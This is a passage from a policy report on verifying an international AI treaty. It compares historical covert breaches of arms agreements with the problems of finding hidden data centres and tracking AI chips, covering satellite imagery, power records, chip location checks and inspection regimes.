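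China would also need less new law than the United States to let inspectors in. Article 37 of the secrecy law allows organizations to share state secrets with foreigners under state rules, which the government can write itself. The law protects secrets that China has promised another country to keep, so it could cover confidential reports from a treaty body. In the United States, Congress would probably have to approve comparable access to military sites. Chinese leaders could admit inspectors to a laboratory about as quickly as they could close it to the public, if they decided to comply.

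## What states did in secret after signing arms agreements

No government has had the chance to break an AI treaty, so the best evidence on covert programs comes from agreements on older weapons. Since the 1970s, several states have secretly done nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work they had promised not to do. Outsiders learned of it from inspectors, defectors, spies and those states' later governments. Many of the accusations come from the United States, which reports every year on other states' compliance and is a rival of most of the states it accuses.

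### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program just as it agreed to a ban. The United States had ended its program in November 1969, and Britain then proposed what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and allowed inspectors to visit sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions.

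Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Soviet decision to expand the program to the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The program had begun in 1928. It became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975, and by then it was growing into a network of 40 to 50 facilities, some under a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight reserve plants could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the program's staff at 25,000 to 32,000.

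In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in January 1984, but it knew little about the program until October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program and denied it each time. According to Leitenberg, his own military officials were also lying to him about it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

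Nobody outside Russia knows whether work on the Soviet biological weapons program ever stopped. Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996, and three of the laboratories remain closed to outsiders. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) asserts that Russia absorbed the Soviet program and still runs an offensive one. Russia denies this, and the treaty has no inspectors to check.

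### Secret nuclear work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the 1990s, the agency's inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments had declared.

**Iraq** ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it spent the equivalent of $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991 on a weapons program with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The press had speculated about a secret program before 1991, but an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency later acknowledged that the agency had no hard information at the time. Iraq was then 18 to 30 months away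 from having enough material for a bomb.

The program came to light because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Even then, Iraq disclosed the program only in stages. In October 1991 it admitted that one site was used for weapons work, and it revealed much more after the general who had supervised its weapons programs defected in August 1995. The revelations included a rushed 1990 plan to make a bomb from uranium under IAEA inspection, according to exportcontrols.info. By December 1998 the agency had determined the full extent of the program and dismantled it, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

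North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. Within months they found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its plutonium work under a 1994 deal with the United States. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium as well. Although inspectors had caught the plutonium violation quickly, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

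**Iran** accepted inspections in 1974. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly identified two undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The agency had information that the work began in the late 1980s. Iran denied that such a program had existed. The agency found no sign of a hidden supply chain for nuclear material beyond the activities Iran had declared late, so Iran seems to have prepared to build a bomb without making the material for one. At the end of 2024 Iran still had not explained uranium particles at two other undeclared sites that the agency linked to work around 2003.

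**Libya** ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but carried out secret nuclear work from the early 1980s. In the late 1990s it began buying enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 several governments stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up the program. It had acquired a bomb design and thousands of centrifuge components but had assembled few working centrifuges.

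Syria built an undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

### Chemical weapons and a banned missile

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared 26 locations and handed over its declared chemicals, which other countries destroyed. From 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, reported gaps in the declaration. It also found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017.

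Inspectors could not establish what Syria had kept until President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government gave them access and documents, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists over 100 more locations that may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited just over 20 of them. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs by September. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

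Outsiders had heard about Russia's Novichok nerve agent program but could not inspect it. Soviet chemists developed the agents before the chemical weapons treaty existed, and one of the chemists described the work publicly in 1992. Russia joined the treaty in 1997 without declaring them. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who made it. British officials said Russia had produced small amounts within the previous decade, which Russia denies. The State Department again listed Russia among the states that had broken the treaty in its findings for 2021 (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

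The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence dated the first tests to about 2008, and NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018. Russia eventually put the missile on display but said its range was just under the limit. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

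### Years to exposure

The dates below are approximate. If a program predated the treaty, the count starts when the treaty took effect for that state. A formal accusation can come years before anyone has strong proof, so the table gives both dates.

| Case | Hidden breach began | First formal accusation or inspectors' finding | Strong confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1984 (9 years) | 1992 (17 years) |
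| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 (10 years) | 1991 (10 years) |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 (3 years) | 1992 (3 years) |
| North Korea, uranium | Late 1990s | 2002 (4 years) | 2010 (12 years) |
| Iran, nuclear | Late 1980s | 2002 (14 years) | 2015 (27 years) |
| Libya, nuclear | Early 1980s | 2003 (21 years) | 2003 (21 years) |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2008 (7 years) | 2011 (10 years) |
| Syria, chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 (1 year) | 2026 (12 years) |
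| Russia, Novichok | 1997 | 2018 (20 years) | 2018 (20 years), disputed by Russia |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2014 (6 years) | 2018 (10 years), disputed by Russia |

The median time is about 8 years to an accusation and 12 to confirmation. Either would be far too slow for an AI treaty if a secret project could catch up within a year, as in Gan's example.

The table probably exaggerates how long other governments knew nothing. British intelligence had concluded by 2000 that Khan's network was supplying a customer that was probably Libya, three years before the public found out. Governments often keep such knowledge quiet to protect their sources or to learn more. Under an AI treaty, Washington or Beijing might therefore warn the other privately years before accusing it publicly.

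### States that kept their promises

Most parties to these treaties are not known to have violated them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the NPT. These are the five already described, plus South Korea and Yugoslavia, and they make up under 4 percent of the roughly 185 non-nuclear members. None built a bomb while a member. Baker also finds no attempt to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from an inspected site, although Iraq's 1990 plan came close.

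South Africa went further and gave up weapons it already had. According to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, it built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled them by 1991, joined the NPT that year and publicly disclosed them in 1993. It had built the weapons in secret before joining the treaty, so it broke no promise by building them. Inspectors later checked its records and found no sign that it had kept anything back.

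Chemical disarmament was slow but mostly genuine. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of it under international inspection. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, eleven years after its deadline. It missed the deadline openly, so other states knew what was left. Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes, so the Novichok case looks like a small amount held back from a very large disarmament.

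States also have a good record of complying with nuclear test bans. Baker knows of no clear violation, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's tests. There is some doubt about an apparent explosion over the southern oceans in 1979, and the State Department believes that Russia has carried out some very small tests since 1996 without giving the notice that a 1974 treaty requires.

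The 4 percent figure is a poor guide to AI because most NPT members never had the means or the wish to build a bomb, while an AI treaty would depend mainly on two great powers that have both. The closest comparison is the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, where the record is worse. Moscow violated the biological weapons ban on a massive scale, and probably violated the chemical and missile treaties too. Nobody has shown a comparable American breach. The State Department finds that the United States complied with all its agreements, but it is judging its own government. Leitenberg offers better evidence. He reports that Soviet intelligence searched for a secret American biological program for two decades and never found one.

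Moscow complied better with arms agreements when inspectors were monitoring it. Baker examines the three American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties with extensive verification, and the only serious secret violation either side alleged was Russia's 9M729 missile. This supports the earlier low estimates for covert training runs, but only if inspectors can actually count the chips.

### Whether the treaties caused the secrecy

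The Soviet biological weapons program is the critics' best case, because the Soviet Union expanded it at about the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons. But the program was already 43 years old when Soviet leaders approved the expansion, and it had always been secret. Leitenberg attributes the new work to advances in molecular genetics, which Soviet scientists hoped would produce agents that vaccines and antibiotics could not stop. The ban probably affected the program's form more than its existence, since a government that could legally make biological weapons would have had less need to put much of the work in a nominally civilian organization.

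The United States may have given Moscow another reason to cheat. Starting in 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the American program ended, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was secretly continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, months before the Soviet decision. If Soviet leaders believed the messages, this would be a case of one government cheating because it thought its rival was. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages made no difference. He also found no mention of them in Soviet leadership papers, but the papers he had date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

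The secret programs behind Syria's chemical weapons and Russia's Novichok agents also began before either country was bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty made both programs illegal, and each state gave up most of its stock and hid the rest.

In most of the nuclear cases, the secret program began years after the government joined the treaty. Iraq's weapons program began about 12 years after it ratified the NPT, and Iran's began almost 20 years after. Neither government seems to have signed with the intent to cheat. Iran went through a revolution and a war with Iraq after ratifying, and the leaders who started the secret work had not negotiated the treaty. Russia began developing its missile under Vladimir Putin, almost two decades after Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. A halt to AI development that had to last for decades would also face the risk that later leaders would secretly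 break it.

These states would have hidden their work to some extent even without the treaty. Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, and both built nuclear weapons in secret. So did South Africa before it joined. A state close to a bomb has good reason to fear sanctions or an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then moved toward a more dispersed and better hidden program. Arnold expects threats of sabotage to have the same effect on AI projects.

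Russia's 9M729 missile is the clearest example of secrecy that a treaty caused. Russia openly built missiles of similar range for its ships, which the INF Treaty allowed, and China, which was not a party, openly deployed the kind that the treaty banned. The secrecy ended once the treaty did. The United States publicly tested a ground-launched missile of the banned range 16 days later, and in 2024 Russia fired a new one at Ukraine and announced it on television. But in its first two decades, the treaty led the two sides to destroy nearly 2,700 such missiles and, as far as anyone knows, did not lead either to develop others in secret.

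Governments can also leave a treaty rather than cheat on it. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses in 2002 and built the defenses in public. A treaty that is easy to leave gives states less reason for secrecy, though it also gives them less protection. Under the MIRI draft, a country that left and resumed the race would be treated as a target, so a government that wanted to resume frontier work might decide it was safer to stay in and hide the work.

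A fair test would also count the programs that never started. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of the difference, so the NPT is not the only cause. Even if it accounts for only a small share, it prevented more weapons programs than it drove into secrecy.

### Exemptions and weak inspections

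Nearly all the serious breaches happened where inspectors had no right to look, or did not use it.

| Breach | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No inspections at all |
| Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria's reactor | Inspectors checked mainly declared sites |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Other states never demanded a surprise inspection |
| Novichok | Routine checks covered listed chemicals, and these were not on the list until 2020 |
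| 9M729 missile | On-site inspections had ended in 2001 |

The gap in nuclear inspections was partly deliberate. According to experts cited by Baker, negotiators around 1970 thought that national intelligence agencies would find any secret sites, that most states could not build a complete nuclear supply chain on their own, and that governments would not accept inspectors roaming freely. Iraq proved them wrong on the first two. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice, and 142 states had one in force by the end of 2024. In Baker's judgment, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while bound by an Additional Protocol, and inspectors did detect some of its undeclared activity. This record is encouraging but short, and it may make inspections look more effective than they are, because a government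 that plans to cheat can decline to sign.

The chemical weapons treaty had a stronger inspection power from the start. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, but none has ever done so. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on data from 33 arms treaties and observes that states do not use this right when a great power backs the violator. Russia protected Syria in this way. Under an AI treaty, the main suspects would be great powers themselves. The paper therefore proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

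Russia also seems to have used an exemption in developing the 9M729. The INF Treaty let a state test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence in 2018, Russia fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible, but together they showed that a banned weapon worked. An AI developer might similarly run several permitted computing jobs that add up to a prohibited one.

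The Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground explosions, and the United States used the exemption heavily. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the signing, and in 1993 the Energy Department disclosed 204 previously unannounced tests. These tests were legal and there were no inspectors to deceive, so the government was hiding them from the public and Soviet analysts. This is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement that covers only civilian work, and it suggests that governments would use a military exemption heavily and keep part of the work secret.

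### Programs that nobody has found

The table of exposure times includes only programs that someone exposed, so the best-hidden programs are the most likely to be missing. The average exposure time is therefore too low, by an amount that nobody can measure directly.

An example shows how large the error could be. If 100 secret programs all began 30 years ago and each year outsiders exposed 4 percent of those still hidden, a program would stay hidden for 25 years on average. After 30 years, outsiders would have exposed about 71 programs, which would have stayed hidden for only about 12 years on average. An analyst who knew only about those 71 would conclude that programs stay hidden for about half as long as they really do, and would miss the other 29.

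Known cases also come disproportionately from states that went through an upheaval. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Syria's government fell. Baker points out that new leaders often have reasons to reveal what their predecessors hid. The United States and China have had no such upheaval since they joined these treaties, so a clean record is weaker evidence of compliance for them than for a state whose archives have been opened.

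China may be an example. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, although it joined the ban in 1984 and has never declared such a program. If the assessment is right, the program has gone without public confirmation for about 40 years, longer than any case in the table. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is right, and the State Department itself cannot say whether China has dismantled any program it had.

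Baker gives a reason to think few nuclear programs remain undiscovered. States want the bomb largely for deterrence and prestige, and a weapon nobody knows about provides neither. Only Israel and South Africa were slow to reveal that they had one. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union never advertised. It may be weaker for AI too, because a secret model could still help a government break into foreign networks or design weapons.

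Governments can also suspect secret programs that do not exist. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. IAEA inspectors who returned that winter found no evidence of this, but the United States invaded in March 2003. American investigators later established that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had not restarted it. The agencies were readier to believe Iraq was rebuilding the program because they had missed it in the 1980s.

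## Physical traces: uranium, chemical agents and data centers compared

Most known violators of arms treaties hid their work where inspectors had no right to look. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would also have to know where to look, which depends on a program's **signature**, a trace that lets outsiders recognize it. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building have a weaker signature than a nuclear or chemical weapons program. Critics of AI treaties expect the same of hidden AI work in general, but a data center that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

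### Uranium and nuclear tests

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both take large industrial plants to make. IAEA inspectors audit this material somewhat as a bank audits cash. For each site, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the answer would be zero. The agency worries about a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, which is roughly enough for a first bomb. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

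Accounting is less reliable at very large plants. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing without the records showing it. That is enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also use seals and cameras and stay on site constantly.

**Environmental sampling** can reveal material that a government never declared, which accounts cannot do. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine single uranium particles to see how enriched they are. This dust is very hard to remove completely, so a sample can expose work that ended years ago. The uranium particles that Iran never explained came from samples like these. But inspectors have to reach the right building first. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images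 to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections.

Nuclear tests can be detected from much farther away. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock that seismometers record thousands of kilometers away, and other stations measure radioactive gases in the air. The monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty can detect an explosion of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, almost anywhere.

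Unlike a nuclear test explosion, an AI training run sends no physical trace across the border when it ends, so outsiders have to find the computers.

### Chemical agents

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison to data centers than uranium is, because most of the ingredients and equipment have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Some pesticide plants could make nerve agents if their equipment were changed. An inspector who finds such a plant still has to establish what it has been making to know whether there is a violation.

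The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the agents and their main **precursors**, the chemicals used to make them. Companies that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals must report this through their governments. In a normal year, the OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites out of several thousand. Its inspectors compare records with equipment and can take samples. Some chemical traces last for years. In 1992, investigators collected soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq, and a British laboratory found traces of mustard gas and sarin from an attack four years earlier.

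The treaty's challenge inspections of suspected sites also rely on traces that last. The suspected government has to bring inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108 hours. In the meantime, it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Four and a half days would be far too long at a data center, where operators could stop a run and erase the evidence within hours. Even the 24 hours in MIRI's plan would leave time for that, although moving thousands of chips that quickly would be hard.

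In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. They are industrial sites that need a lot of power and cooling, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies.

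### What satellites show

The chips in a large cluster use a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site of that size needs electrical substations, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, most of which stand outdoors.

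The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much an analyst can learn about data centers from ordinary satellite photographs. In one case, Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete at a 100-megawatt data center it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. But a photograph from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

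The other case is Colossus, a center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. The analyst identified three substations and estimated from the size of one that its capacity was 150 megawatts, which the local utility's figures broadly confirmed. Aerial photographs also revealed a breach of local rules, showing 35 gas turbines by April 2025 when xAI had permission for 15. A campaign group had hired an airplane to take them, but a satellite could have taken similar ones.

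Estimates of total power were much rougher. The research group Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, enough for about 140,000 to 360,000 H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. A government could therefore declare a site and still keep tens of thousands of undeclared chips there without any visible change in satellite images.

The photographs also cannot show which chips are inside or what they are doing, and in both cases the analyst already knew where the data center was. The Federation of American Scientists study warns that even very large centers may look too ordinary to find without knowing where to look, and that smaller ones can sit inside existing buildings. Heat-sensing satellites might help. One launched in March 2026 can pick out details 3.5 meters across, but the study did not test this method on a data center.

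### Why smaller sites are hard to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and none of the sites was deliberately hidden.

Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt site, which can power roughly 10,000 H100s, usually has cooling towers or large chillers. Its computers might fit in a building of only 2,000 square meters, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since just 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have one. The cooling equipment at a one-megawatt site looks like the equipment on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

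The power figures below use Scher and Thiergart's estimate. The last column gives rough guesses about a site a government is trying to hide.

| Undeclared site | Power | What is visible outside | Chance that satellites and power data expose it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts | Substations, generators, long rows of cooling equipment | About 80 percent |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is too large for the building | About 35 percent |
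| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | About 5 percent |
| 100 H100s | 0.13 megawatts | Almost nothing | Under 1 percent |

The guesses for the two largest sites could easily be wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but do not rule it out. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public ones.

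The MIRI draft sets its limits far below what satellites can detect. Training on about 400 H100s could break the draft's ban on training runs within a month, and would use about half a megawatt.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because AI chips often run day and night while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Scher and colleagues suggest that unusual power use should lead to an inspection, and that governments might share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But many other businesses also use power steadily. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. According to a 2023 estimate, there were about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide (likely range 335 to 1,325) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government could also generate its own power, and then nothing unusual would appear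 in the grid's records.

More efficient chips would weaken these signs over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the work of 100,000 H100s would need about 12 megawatts instead of 130. The MIRI draft's limits on chip research would slow this trend.

### Why MIRI would rather track chips

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and would search for hidden buildings as a backup. They worry most about a training run spread over many sites. For example, a government could split 100,000 H100s among 20 buildings, each with 5,000 chips and using about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a government could afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive.

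A 2024 paper argues that most data centers have little to do with AI. At the time, AI accounted for less than 20 percent of the electricity data centers used. Inspectors who visited every large center would waste much of their time and would have to ask for access to secret government networks that might contain no AI chips.

Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip before it left and track it to a declared data center. In this respect, chips are easier to control than chemicals, which thousands of plants can make, and perhaps easier than uranium, which many countries can mine.

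Large sites are an exception to this preference. Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centers could work if a treaty only required finding clusters of more than about 50,000 chips.

### How inspectors could follow a chip

An inspector can visit a data center and compare serial numbers with a register, but serial numbers can mislead. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China and showed inspectors non-working copies of the missing servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that inspectors should check that equipment runs, and suggests asking an owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

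A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could stop a powerful state from doing this.

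*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, the Georgetown center that studied Chinese military contracts, calls this method, backed by physical inspections, the best available for enforcing American export controls. It also warns that lawmakers have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. CSET has no doubt that smugglers are getting chips into China but says nobody knows how many.

Congress has been considering such a system since May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the Chip Security Act would make companies such as Nvidia add location checks to AI chips before exporting them. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill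 Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. The bill was still pending in mid-November 2026.

Export controls would let engineers test the technology, but they cover only part of what a treaty would need. They help Washington find American chips abroad but give Beijing no information about the much larger number inside the United States.

### Chips that tracking could miss

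Tracking chips from the factory covers only those made after tracking begins. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on what a cheating state could hide, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses.

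Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the chips, or 3 million, though it looked only for large sites. Inspectors with the legal power to demand records from sellers and owners could locate many more. They would need to start before governments signed an agreement, to leave less time for hiding chips.

Another gap is that records from Taiwan's TSMC would not include the chips that Chinese manufacturers make for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American export control chief, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since. If outsiders underestimated a year's production of 200,000 by a quarter, they would miss 50,000 chips.

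A treaty would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories as well as foreign ones. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They believe nobody could secretly build a new factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China would find it easier to underreport its known factories' output.

Both problems become worse if a cheating government can spread training over many sites instead of gathering its missing chips in one place. Each site would be harder to detect, although the government would have more buildings to guard and more people to keep quiet.

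### Checking the data centers that states declare

Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody used a declared data center for a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
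- meters that measure signs of activity such as power use, to test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The layers are meant to be independent, so a government that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The last three could start soon because they need little new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly. The three technical layers could give stronger evidence, but a state could probably get around them until engineers had done much more work. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task and count satellite images only as a supplement.

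*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly concludes that governments could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared AI project, but could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, as a cap on training would require. The report estimates that governments could verify such rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring equipment in data centers and build at least one center that both sides trusted to check sensitive results. Detailed limits on AI weapons would remain very hard to verify.

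Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult, for example by assuming that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Their finding is encouraging, but it depends on work that governments have mostly not begun, and nobody has tested the full system against a state that was trying to cheat. The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their contributors overlap. Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on the Oxford report and the study with Thiergart, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

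### How much doubt governments will accept

No combination of these methods would find every hidden chip, so governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

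American negotiators had earlier asked for as many as 20 visits, and they lowered the number partly because seismology had improved. But no measurement could show that seven visits were enough and three were not. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate. The governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. The governments eventually settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground tests and so needed no inspections.

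An AI treaty would involve similar bargaining. Suppose satellites and power records narrow the search to 200 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which hides a forbidden cluster. Seven random visits a year would give inspectors a 3.5 percent chance of finding it. Fifty would give them a 25 percent chance, which was enough to deter a government that trusted its rival in the earlier example. If the government thought its rival was cheating too, deterring it would take 100 visits. The right number therefore depends on how much each side fears the other and on the quality of the satellites.

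Opponents of a treaty can also use technical doubts to block it. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents assumed the worst and argued that any chance of evasion made a ban unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to build and hide. Daley expects the same argument about small AI clusters.

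More inspections might not settle whether a country is complying. Inspectors who learn enough about a data center to rule out cheating may also learn how a rival trains its models or which sites its military depends on. The rival then restricts their access, which leaves more doubt, and skeptics in the inspecting country demand still more access. Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing monitoring equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, which he considers far too slow for AI.

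## Research, software and people: AI work that leaves few traces

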